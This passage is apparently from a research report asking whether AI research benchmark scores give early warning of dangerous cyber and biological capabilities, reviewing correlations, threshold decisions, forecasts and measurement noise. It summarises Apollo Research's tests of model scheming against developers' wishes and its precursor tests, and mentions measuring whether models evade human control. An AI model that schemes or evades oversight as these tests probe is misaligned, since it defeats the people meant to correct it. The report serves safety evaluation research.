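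Model size, like release date, can produce a general factor. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) studied a leaderboard of open models and argued that the dominant factor was largely a proxy for model size. According to Zhu, adjusting for size lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48.

These adjustments may remove too much. Newer models have better training data and methods, so a model's date partly reflects its real ability. If improvements in reasoning made every model since 2024 better at both AI research and hacking, adjusting for the date would hide a real connection. The adjusted figure is still the right one for judging whether AI research scores are useful as a warning, because a forecaster who knows the date can use the time trend without measuring AI research.

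Krakauer's analysis comes closest to the comparison within a quarter. It splits the models into release periods and compares four benchmarks in each. The average correlation was 0.90 for eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 0.73 for seven models from the next six months, and 0.43 for four models after that. Reasoning models appeared in the last period, so the decline could mean that developers have begun to specialise and that one ability is becoming a poorer guide to another. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish this.

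### "Claudiness" and developers' priorities

Epoch AI found a second component in its data, but its statistical significance was borderline. Models that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness".

The pattern has partly lasted. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude did better at software engineering than their general ECI scores suggest. Claude's weakness in mathematics may be shrinking, since the mathematics scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their general scores.

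Epoch AI considers two explanations for why benchmark scores rise together. One deep ability may improve everything, so a developer cannot raise one skill much without raising the rest. Or the abilities may be separate, and developers may work on all of them because customers want them all. Past scores would look much the same either way. Claudiness is weak evidence for the second explanation, because it suggests that Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not automatically make its models exceptional at mathematics.

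If one deep ability drives all the scores, a jump in a model's AI research score should come with a jump in its cyber and biology scores. If the abilities are separate, a company could raise the AI research score alone by training a model specifically to automate its own research. Anthropic's unreleased Model 2, whose lead was much clearer on the researcher test than on the AECI, may be an example. Correlations measured on general-purpose models become less reliable as companies train more models for internal research.

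Zhu's data show a similar pattern. In a three-factor analysis with the effect of date removed, the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench and the professional work in GDPval followed one factor, while graduate-level science questions and instruction following followed another. This split is only suggestive, because the comparison with random data supported a single factor. But AI research suites and cyber suites both consist largely of long agentic tasks, so an AI research score could plausibly predict a model's cyber skill better than its general score does, though there is less reason to expect this for biology.

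### Predicting a benchmark from the others

A second factor can improve a forecast even if it is too weak to stand out in a factor analysis. Zhu tested this by hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the other 11, for models not used to fit the forecasting method.

Four of the benchmarks were economic, meaning they imitate paid work: GDPval, Terminal-Bench, a set of banking tasks and a test of using software tools with a simulated customer. The table shows how well Zhu could predict scores on them.

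| Information used for the prediction | Share of variation predicted (R²) |
|---|---|
| Release date and measures of scale | 0.459 |
| Average score on the other benchmarks | 0.771 |
| Three factors from the other benchmarks | 0.808 |

The average score predicted much more than the date and scale did, so the date alone does not explain the correlations between benchmarks. Using three factors instead of the average improved prediction by 3.7 percentage points (95% interval 1.9 to 5.5), a small gain but unlikely to be due to chance.

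The gain appeared only with linear methods, which add up weighted scores. With methods based on decision trees, which split the models into groups, the three factors did about 20 points worse than the average. Zhu gives more weight to the linear results because those methods predicted better overall and because 96 configurations give a tree little to learn from. Still, the advantage depends on the method, which makes it a weak basis for an alarm.

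Zhu's study tests incremental validity more carefully than the others here, but the benchmarks Zhu hid and then predicted were economic tests, not tests of dangerous capabilities. None of the 12 benchmarks was a suite of AI research tasks. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the others stayed in the table, which made the prediction easier. We can't tell from this study whether cyber scores behave like economic scores. If they do, a general index will capture most of what can be predicted, and an AI research score could add a few points at best.

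### Scores on dangerous capabilities

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared models' general capability scores with their scores on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a test of knowledge that could help with attacks. Across about two dozen chat models, the rank correlation between the two was 0.875 for biology, 0.811 for chemistry and 0.860 for cyber. The paper prints these figures with a minus sign because it counts a model as safer when it knows less.

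The results support the preference for tracking a general index. But the models ranged from tiny ones to some of the largest open models of the time, and a wide range of sizes inflates correlations just as a wide range of dates does. The computing power used in training had a correlation of 0.911 with biology knowledge, slightly higher than the general score's. All the models are now old, and the test measures knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack.

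METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares skills that are further apart, estimating time horizons from nine existing benchmarks. In software, mathematics contests and science questions, horizons were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. On tasks that involved using a computer through its screen or a web browser, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system doubled only about every 20 months.

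The gap in levels limits what a high correlation can show. If one horizon is 50 times shorter than another and both double every four months, the shorter one is almost two years behind, even though the correlation over time is nearly perfect. METR did not include any dangerous capability in the comparison, but it listed CVE-Bench (a hacking test) and ProtocolQA (a test about laboratory procedures) as possible future work.

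Cyber time horizons, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, are also growing quickly. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that the horizon at 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months. The time horizon on METR's suite of software and research tasks had been doubling about every four months since 2024. The similar pace is only weak evidence of a shared ability, as it would be for any two steadily rising scores.

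Departures from the trend are more informative. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks and estimates that Claude Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the cyber trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. If AI research scores track cyber skill, Mythos Preview should also have been unusually far ahead in AI research, and further ahead than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI did not make that comparison.

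Anthropic's next model, Mythos 5, was modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber benchmarks but scored lower on the test of whether it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. This is only one pair of models, and the test may be noisy, so the result is little more than a reason to collect more data.

It is hard to test whether AI research scores predict autonomy because the two are measured in nearly the same way. METR's time horizon serves as a measure of both AI research ability and how much a model can do without help. AISI also uses its cyber time horizon as a measure of autonomy. A correlation between two such measures would show little about whether a model would, for example, evade human control.

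### What a direct test would need

None of these studies measures how much an AI research score adds to a general capability index in predicting dangerous capabilities. The evidence supports a general factor and suggests that a general index would capture most of the information in an AI research score. It is unknown whether the rest helps predict cyber or biological skill.

The missing test is a simple regression across models:

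cyber score = a + b × general index + c × AI research score + d × release date + error

If the coefficient c is close to zero, a developer who already knows a model's general score and release date learns almost nothing about its cyber skill from its AI research score.

To avoid overlap, the general index would have to exclude both the AI research tests and the cyber tests. Epoch AI's online tool would help, because it lets people choose the benchmarks for their own version of the index. All of a model's scores would also have to come from the same version of the model. Some evaluators tested an early version of Mythos Preview whose cyber skill was close to GPT-5.5's, while others tested a much stronger version from April.

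Finding enough models would be harder. If the correlation between AI research and cyber scores is 0.2 after controlling for the general index and the date, an analyst would need about 190 models to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the correlation is 0.5, about 30 would be enough. The most realistic tests of AI research have covered only a handful of models, so for now an analyst would have to use cheaper engineering suites, many of which are saturated.

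Running the same regression with biology as the outcome would help explain the result. If c is clearly positive for cyber and close to zero for biology, the AI research score probably reflects skill at agentic coding. An ordinary coding benchmark might then predict cyber skill just as well, so the analyst should add one to the regression and see whether c shrinks.

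## Testing whether AI research measurements move first

Even if AI research scores correlate with dangerous capabilities, they give early warning only if they rise first. The clearest published test of whether a precursor rises before a danger looks at a different precursor and a different danger, but its method would work equally well for AI research.

### Apollo's back-test

A back-test checks whether an alarm would have worked on models that already exist. In May 2024, Apollo Research built precursor tests for scheming. Some required a model to reason about its own situation, and others to keep track of what another person knew. In December 2024, Apollo released tests of scheming itself, which give a model a goal and let it discover that its developers or users want something else. Apollo later ran 22 models through every test 100 times and checked whether results on the precursor tests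 would have given advance warning of scheming on the later tests.

Each test has easy, medium and hard versions, which differ in how much help they give. In one precursor test, the model has to write an email containing a word that a filter keeps scrambling. The easy version explains the filter and names the file that lists the blocked words. The medium version suggests trying out the phrase first and looking for clues. The hard version gives no hint.

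Apollo looked for rules such as "no model that averages only 0.3 on the precursor tests scores above 0.1 on the scheming tests." Such a rule would let a developer safely wait for a precursor score of 0.3 before acting. Apollo tried ten thresholds for each kind of test, giving 100 pairs at every level of difficulty. Some pairs produced few misses, but many of those were rules that a model could hardly break, such as one that counted scheming as dangerous only above 0.85. When the two thresholds were equal, or the precursor threshold was higher, models often reached the scheming threshold without reaching the precursor threshold. Apollo considers such error rates unacceptable where the stakes are high.

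The easy precursor tests were somewhat useful predictors, while the hard ones were useless or misleading. Most of the hard tests depended on a single unexpected insight. For example, a model writing an email has little reason to suspect that something is altering its words, so even very capable models often failed to check and scored zero. A developer who relied on the hard tests might have had no warning that a model was already able to scheme.

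On the shared-ability route, this is a problem of relative difficulty. Suppose one ability drives both tests and grows by v units a year. If D_Y is the difficulty of the dangerous task and D_M is the difficulty of the precursor, then

lead = (D_Y − D_M) / v

Ho and colleagues measured progress of 0.55 units a year. At that rate, a precursor 0.55 units easier than the dangerous task gives a year's warning, or six months' if the rate doubles, while one that is harder by the same amount gives its warning a year too late. AI research tests can also be too hard to give warning in time. Models still score low on InnovationEval, so a developer who waited for a high score on it would learn very late about hacking skills that models already have.

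Apollo's precursors also largely measured general capability. Precursor scores correlated with a general intelligence index at 0.816, while scheming scores correlated with it at only 0.412, which was not statistically significant. If general capability were all the two sets of tests shared, their scores would correlate at 0.816 × 0.412, or about 0.34, and precursor scores would account for only 11% of the variation in scheming scores.

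These results apply only partly to AI research. Scheming scores are hard to predict because they depend on a model's inclinations as well as its abilities. Hacking tests mostly measure ability, so their scores should be easier to predict. But AI research tests weren't designed to measure components of hacking, whereas Apollo designed its precursors as necessary components of scheming. Apollo also compared scores instead of dates, so it never observed a delay between one ability and another. It inferred which would appear first from which tests models did better on.

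### Simple proxies and trend forecasts

Other researchers have had more success with simple tests. In *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Brown, Du Toit and colleagues generated small tasks meant to measure qualities such as persistence and adaptability, then compared the results with those from SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software. Scores on an adaptability task based on developmental psychology correlated with SWE-bench scores at 0.95, and three other tasks had correlations above 0.8. Scores on one task that takes about ten steps correlated strongly with scores on many tests that take hundreds.

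This fits Apollo's finding that easier tests predict better. But a strong general factor would produce the same result, and the best of several proxies will usually look better than it is. Brown and colleagues' forecasts of SWE-bench scores from the small tasks were correct but had large error bars.

We can check one set of forecasts against later results. In March 2025, Pimpale and colleagues predicted benchmark scores in two steps. They used a model's release date to predict its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers, and then used that rating to predict its benchmark score. In tests on past data, this method had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points for the best models, compared with 12.5 for predictions made directly from the release date. Some of these tests involved predicting only two months ahead.

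Pimpale and colleagues' best guess was that well-optimised agents would reach 90% on Cybench, the hacking test, in December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had solved every challenge it was given, in all ten attempts at each. Anthropic used only 35 of the 40 challenges, but the model would have scored 87.5% even if it had failed the other five. The milestone therefore came at least about eight months early, at the very edge of the interval. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might underestimate the speed of progress because it didn't allow for the new reasoning models.

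They also expected AI agents to match experts on RE-Bench around December 2026, the same month as the Cybench milestone, so their general trend did not put AI research skill ahead of hacking skill. The interval for RE-Bench was wide, from August 2025 to May 2033, partly because METR could supply scores for only eight models. The AI research score was harder to forecast than the hacking score, which is a drawback in an early warning.

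### The order in which models reached thresholds

Developers' decisions are another record of what came first. They announce these decisions in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. The table draws on Anthropic's cards for two Claude models and on OpenAI's card for GPT-5, its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In OpenAI's safety framework, "Critical" is a more severe level than "High".

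| Date | Developer and model | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5 | Treated as High in biology and chemistry |
| March 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.4 Thinking | First general-purpose OpenAI model with safeguards for High cyber capability |
| April 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | Strong biology safeguards; limited release because of cyber skill; below the AI research threshold |
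| July 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | High in biology and cyber; below High in AI self-improvement |
| September 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | First OpenAI model at Critical in cyber |
| September 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 | Above the first biology threshold and below the second; AI research risk still low |

Biology safeguards came first, then cyber safeguards, and OpenAI's models were still below its AI research threshold in July 2026. If all the thresholds were equally demanding, this order would be strong evidence against using AI research measurements as the first warning of other dangerous capabilities.

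But Anthropic's AI research threshold is much more demanding than its first biology threshold. The biology threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use a known type of weapon. The AI research threshold requires a model that doubles the pace of AI progress or could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Models could reach the biology threshold years before the AI research one, even if their skill at AI research had improved first.

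The developers also required different amounts of proof. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it added the safeguards as a precaution, as it had for the earlier ChatGPT agent. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview had passed the first biology threshold, and protected the model anyway.

For AI research, Anthropic resolved its doubts the other way. Its suite of research tasks was already saturated before Mythos Preview, so the suite could no longer rule the danger out. Anthropic still judged the model to be below the threshold, mainly because in daily use it didn't seem close to replacing researchers. If Anthropic's rule had been to add safeguards unless the tests ruled the danger out, it would have added them for AI research by Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026. That is before Anthropic restricted a model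 for its cyber skill, so whether AI research or cyber came first depends on the standard of proof.

A list of formal thresholds also leaves out some important decisions. Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview after seeing what the model could do, although its safety framework didn't require it to.

Scores on fixed tests are a better guide to the order in which abilities appear because they don't depend on how cautious a company is. UK AISI found that models first beat people with PhDs on open-ended biology questions in early 2024, and on questions about fixing failed experiments in the middle of that year. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that would take a person an hour or more, and they completed more than 40% only by mid-2025. AISI first saw a model complete an expert-level cyber task that same year.

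An alarm set to go off when models reached expert level at AI research would have been late for biological knowledge. When models overtook the biologists, they were still well behind people at long software tasks, and that November the experts in RE-Bench still did better than models over eight hours. The alarm might not have been late for practical biology, because the trial in the summer of 2025 found no clear benefit from AI in the laboratory. Software and cyber skills improved over much the same period, so neither is likely to have given much warning of the other.

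### How fast cyber skill has grown

To work out when cyber skill changed, an analyst needs a trend to compare it with, and estimates of that trend have varied. Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, applied METR's method to five sets of hacking tasks and found that the time horizon doubled about every five months. AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell from eight months to 4.7 between November 2025 and February 2026, which raised the implied yearly growth from a factor of 2.8 to 5.9.

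The two estimates behind the drop cover different periods. The slower one uses results going back to 2023. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the faster one starts in late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. A separate study by the safety research firm Lyptus Research shows the same pattern. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports doubling times of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. Most of the apparent acceleration between November and February may therefore have happened a year earlier.

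METR's time horizon for software tasks has grown at a similar rate since late 2024. The two trends show that neither skill has pulled far ahead of the other, but they can't show which sped up first because AISI measured both from the same starting point.

The levels are even less certain than the rates. In mid-2025, Peters put the best models' 50% horizon at six minutes, while UK AISI put it at more than an hour on different tasks. If the horizon doubles every five months, a tenfold gap equals about 17 months of progress, so the choice of tasks alone could produce an apparent lead of six months. An analyst comparing METR's horizon with these cyber results could conclude that AI research skill was far ahead of cyber skill or about level with it, depending on which suite they used.

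A better test would use only one suite for each skill and look at how quickly the scores change. Let ΔM be the rise in the AI research score during one quarter, ΔG the rise in a general index and ΔY the rise in the cyber score. An analyst could fit

ΔY(t) = a + b × ΔY(t−1) + c × ΔG(t−1) + d × ΔM(t−1) + error

If d is clearly positive, quarters of unusually fast growth in AI research skill tend to come before quarters of unusually fast growth in cyber skill. Using changes instead of levels prevents the long upward trend from creating a false relationship. The analyst should also swap M and Y, because cyber scores might predict AI research scores.

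There isn't enough data yet to test whether AI research measurements move first. The eight quarters from late 2024 to late 2026 provide only seven quarterly changes, and so six pairs of consecutive changes. As with the comparison between models, an analyst would need about 30 pairs, or more than seven years of quarterly results, to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5. Tracking several developers separately would produce data faster, but developers copy each other's methods, so their results would not be independent.

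### Did anything forecast the Mythos Preview jump?

The sharpest recent change in a dangerous capability was Claude Mythos Preview's seven-month lead in cyber skill in April 2026. If measurements of AI research ability change before cyber skill does, they should have shown something unusual before April.

According to Epoch AI, the jump affected the ability to find software weaknesses differently from the ability to write code that exploits them. The seven-month lead is mostly in writing exploits. Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6 had turned Firefox weaknesses into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. In a later version of that test, Mythos Preview could do it reliably, using four different flaws.

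The evidence for a jump in the ability to find weaknesses is much less clear. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was also offering up to $100 million in credits for this work, so older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, received results from the model that contained one minor flaw and four false alarms. A forecaster who predicted the number of recorded flaws would partly be predicting how much companies spend looking for them.

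Anthropic published AI research scores for Mythos Preview and the two models before it, Opus 4.5 (released in late 2025) and Opus 4.6 (released in February 2026).

| Research task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up code for AI chips | 252× | 190× | 399× |
| Forecasting a time series (error; lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.80 | 4.55 |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 16.5× | 34× | 51.9× |
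| Training a simulated four-legged robot (score) | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 |
| Building a compiler (tests passed) | 69.4% | 65.8% | 77.2% |
| Internal suite (score) | 0.604 | 0.612 | 0.650 |

Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, one of the six AI research scores doubled, two rose slightly and three got worse. All six improved with Mythos Preview. The AI research scores therefore rose with the cyber scores and gave no clear signal beforehand. An outside evaluator's test on an unpublished machine-learning problem had a similar result. An early version of Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights, while Opus 4.6 had found two.

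The earlier models had already passed the human marks on these tasks before the cyber jump, which could be seen as a successful warning. But a constant warning with no deadline or predicted size for the jump would seem right whatever happened next.

A general index performs about as well. A discussion of *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis on LessWrong, quotes Anthropic as placing Mythos Preview about 5.8 AECI points above its previous trend. That trend rose by 13.6 points a year, so the model was about five months ahead in general capability. The interval for the cyber lead starts at three months, so the two leads may be the same size. The baselines also differ, because Epoch AI compared Mythos Preview with models from several companies and Anthropic compared it only with its own.

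The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI sees the new cyber skills as a by-product of broader gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding, which supports the shared-ability explanation. If AISI is right, Anthropic's AI research suite was easy enough to give advance warning, but models passed it too early for it to show how close the next jump was.

Even a good measurement might have given little warning. Anthropic started using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on 24 February and gave partners a stronger version six weeks later, on 7 April. That version was the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges, solving the harder one in three of ten attempts.

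### Did research speed up before cyber skill did?

On the causal route, the dangerous capabilities of later models should grow faster after AI starts to speed up research.

The first acceleration in cyber skill began too early for this explanation. AISI's faster trend starts in late 2024, but METR's first trial found that AI was slowing experienced developers down in early 2025. Reasoning training is a much more plausible cause because it arrived at the same time as the faster trend.

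The timing is more plausible for spring 2026. METR's estimate that Anthropic had doubled its pace covers the period from October 2025. Six months at 1.9 times the old pace would put a model just over five months ahead of trend by April, close to where Mythos Preview was. However, this agreement is partly circular, because the 1.9 estimate is based partly on Mythos Preview.

Anthropic attributed the jump to human research. The people involved confirmed in interviews that they had made the main advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. Staff had credited Mythos Preview with several major research contributions in its first weeks of use, but these turned out to be smaller or different when Anthropic checked them. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges that its evidence about the main advances is what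 it can least support in public. It also had an interest in attributing the jump to people, since attributing it to AI could have meant that Anthropic's own threshold had been crossed.

A rough calculation supports Anthropic. After Mythos Preview came out, Redwood Research's best guess was that AI had sped up research labour at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.55. If labour and experiments contribute equally to software progress, and software supplies half of total progress, overall progress would be about 1.12 times as fast as the trend. After a year at that pace, a model would be only about six weeks ahead of trend. Getting seven months ahead in that time would require a pace of almost 1.6 times the trend, and even three months, the bottom of Epoch AI's interval, would require 1.25. Redwood Research has little confidence in its guess, but AI would have had to speed up research labour much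 more than that to explain most of the jump.

If faster research improves every skill, progress in biology should have sped up along with progress in cyber. Anthropic measured a smaller and less even change in biology. When biologists wrote a protocol for recovering a virus, those using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those using Opus 4.6 and 5.6 in an earlier trial with Opus 4.5. On virology questions that included images, the score rose from 0.483 to 0.574. But Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.6 on one biosecurity test, and in another trial, graders rated the plans no better than those made with earlier models.

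This uneven result fits a change in training that mainly helped with coding and long agentic tasks. It doesn't rule out the causal route, because the trials had at most 12 people in each group and scores on some of the biology tests were near the maximum. Biology also has no trend line like cyber's, so nobody can say how many months ahead of trend Mythos Preview was there.

An acceleration caused by AI research should continue, whereas progress should return to about its old rate after a one-off cause, such as a new training method or a larger model. Opus 4.7, Anthropic's next release after Mythos Preview, was only about one AECI point above the old trend, although this is weak evidence if Mythos Preview hadn't had time to affect its development. Mythos 5, released in June, completed 36.7% of the attacks in one demanding benchmark, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview, which looks more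 like a one-off jump than a continuing acceleration.

The *GPT-5.6 System Card* rated OpenAI's July models High in cyber. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached Critical, which means that it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This might be the start of the acceleration that the causal route predicts, or it might be another single step, this time at OpenAI.

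### Forecasts of what acceleration would lead to

Because there is so little history to test, METR asked forecasters. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports a pilot study from August 2025 with eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events in general. Both groups estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast and the chance that this would cause great disruption.

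METR measured progress in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. The pace of progress would triple if effective compute grew as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%.

METR then asked how particular test results would change those estimates. Both groups thought that beating people on RE-Bench would tell them little, because many of them already expected it to happen by 2027. A result that people expect can't raise a probability very far. If A is the acceleration and B is the test result, then

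P(A | B) ≤ P(A) / P(B)

A forecaster who gives the acceleration a 20% chance and is 90% sure that AI will beat people on the test can raise the estimate to at most 22% if it does. If the forecaster had given that result only a 25% chance, the estimate could rise to 80%. An alarm level on an AI research measurement therefore has to be one that models might not reach.

The forecasters found a harder test more informative. If AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median estimate would rise from 8% to 18%, while the experts' would barely change, from 20% to 20.5%. METR concludes that this test would resolve most of the disagreement between the groups.

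Models still seem some way from that result, since the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had six days and reviewers rejected the papers they produced. Yet METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has already about doubled. If that is right, much of the acceleration has come before the AI research result that the forecasters thought most informative. A developer waiting for AI to complete month-long projects might not learn of the acceleration until several generations of models had been built at the faster pace.

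The two groups disagreed much more about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a doubling or halving of the world's energy use in a year. The median expert gave each event more than an 18% chance, and the median superforecaster gave each less than 0.5%. When asked to assume that AI progress had become three or even ten times as fast, both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions, so the gap remained. Many experts took a tripling in speed to mean that AI would match people at almost everything, while superforecasters thought that physical limits and human intervention would still prevent most of the damage.

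## Allowing for noise

Many of the differences that matter for an early warning are small. A lead of six months or a jump of a few ECI points can depend on which tasks happened to be in a suite or which model came out in a given month. An analyst needs to know the size of the random error before interpreting a change.

### A single reading of Claude Mythos Preview

In May 2026, METR published a 50% time horizon for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. It was at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The width of that interval in doublings is

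log₂(55 / 8.5) ≈ 2.7

The interval covers more months of progress if time horizons double more slowly. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024, so the interval covers almost 12 months at the slower pace and about eight at the faster one. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber skill. If its AI research ability had jumped by the same amount, this measurement alone could not have shown it.

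The estimate for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, was even less precise. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR put it at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That range contains the newer model's entire interval.

The two models may still be distinguishable even though their intervals overlap, because both attempted the same tasks. If the suite contains too many easy long tasks, for example, both horizons come out too long, and much of that error cancels in a comparison. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticises the wide intervals, and a METR researcher replied that differences between models are generally significant. METR was more cautious in an earlier note, describing the error bars for comparisons as only "a bit smaller" and seeing little point in caring whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.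 The suite may well show which of two models is better but be too noisy to show by how many months.

### Tasks, runs and human times

The suite has 228 tasks, but a model's horizon depends mostly on the tasks it passes about half the time. For the best models of early 2026, those were among the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more. *How to game the METR plot* points out the same problem in 2025, when frontier horizons were between one and four hours and METR had only 14 tasks in that range.

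METR's revision of the suite in January 2026 shows how much horizon estimates depend on the choice of tasks. After METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and corrected others, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, even though the two estimates used mostly the same models. The additional long tasks did improve precision, lowering the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

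A handful of tasks can also produce an apparent leap. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to just over seven, a difference of about three months of progress. Nearly all of its advantage over Opus 4.5 on the public tasks came from RE-Bench, the suite of AI research problems, where it consistently solved one problem that Opus 4.5 had never solved. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the RE-Bench problems, and METR thinks the scores are genuine.

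Variation between runs matters less. If a model attempts each of n tasks k times, the variance of its average success rate is

V_tasks / n + V_runs / (n × k)

where V_tasks is how much the true success rate varies from task to task, and V_runs is how much results vary when the model repeats a task. Suppose there are 30 tasks of similar length. As with GPT-5, the model always passes a third, always fails a third and has mixed results on the rest, here passing half the time. V_tasks is then 0.167 and V_runs is 0.083. Eight attempts at each task give a standard error of 7.7 percentage points. Unlimited attempts would reduce it only to 7.5, whereas doubling the number of tasks would reduce it to 5.4. Evaluators who want a clearer signal should therefore usually spend their money on new tasks.

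The human times add further error. METR timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. By its analysis, 80% of single timed attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates are within a factor of four. These errors lengthen the best models' horizons, because the tasks that appear longest are disproportionately those whose length METR has overestimated. METR's rough correction would cut those horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out a cut of anywhere from zero to 60%.

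Correcting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, lengthens time horizons by 28% to 47%, according to *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026). The growth rate is more stable, as the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. The doubling time could be wrong too if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, but this has not been tested.

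The curve that METR fits can also give a lower estimate if a model's results improve. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length.

### Few models, and which ones count

Estimating a trend also takes enough models. Epoch AI lists 13 reasoning models that set a new ECI record between September 2024 and June 2026, or about seven a year. METR doesn't test every important model, so its series has gaps. In May 2026, it had no time horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

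Analysts often fit the trend only to models that set a record, which distorts it in two ways. A model with a lucky score is more likely to set a record, so the chosen models' scores are on average slightly too high. The fit also misses pauses, because models that don't set a record are left out. Epoch AI scored about 20 new models between mid-June and mid-August 2026, and none beat the 162.5 that Claude Fable 5 had reached on 9 June. By mid-August the trend line was at 164.5. The shortfall was too small to be evidence of a slowdown, but even a much longer pause would have left the fit unchanged.

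Anthropic's index has the same problem. Its trend leaves out models that don't advance the company's frontier, so it excludes Opus 4.7, the release that followed Mythos Preview and fell back close to the old trend.

### Fitting two lines to find a change of pace

To detect a change in the pace of progress, an analyst chooses a date, fits one line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 1 means no change, and a ratio of 2 means the pace has doubled.

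Anthropic did this for Mythos Preview with three break points. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method, lists the slopes in AECI points per year.

| Break point | Earlier slope | Later slope | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

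The earlier slope hardly changes, but the later slope more than doubles when the break moves to Opus 4.6, because the only model after that break is Mythos Preview, two months later. A one-point error in a score two months after the break changes the slope by six points a year, more than a third of the old pace. At six months, the same error changes it by only two. Mythos Preview's score was also one of the least certain, since few of Anthropic's benchmarks were hard enough for it. The ratio of 4.28 is therefore very weak evidence of a fourfold acceleration, while the other two ratios are somewhat better evidence of a doubling. METR's later estimates for Anthropic also ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the method.

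Choosing the breakpoint after seeing the scores adds another source of error, because almost any noisy series seems to bend somewhere. Anthropic tried to guard against this by repeating the analysis for each earlier release, using only the data available at the time, to see whether every model had looked like a turning point when it was released.

Whether a model appears ahead of trend also depends on which companies' models it is compared with. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that outside estimates put Mythos Preview roughly on trend on Epoch AI's public index. According to a reader's comment on the article, those estimates converted Anthropic's own scores to the public scale, which also includes OpenAI's and Google's models. The same model can be far ahead of Anthropic's earlier models and still be close to the industry trend. Todd suggests that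 Anthropic may have just caught up with other companies.

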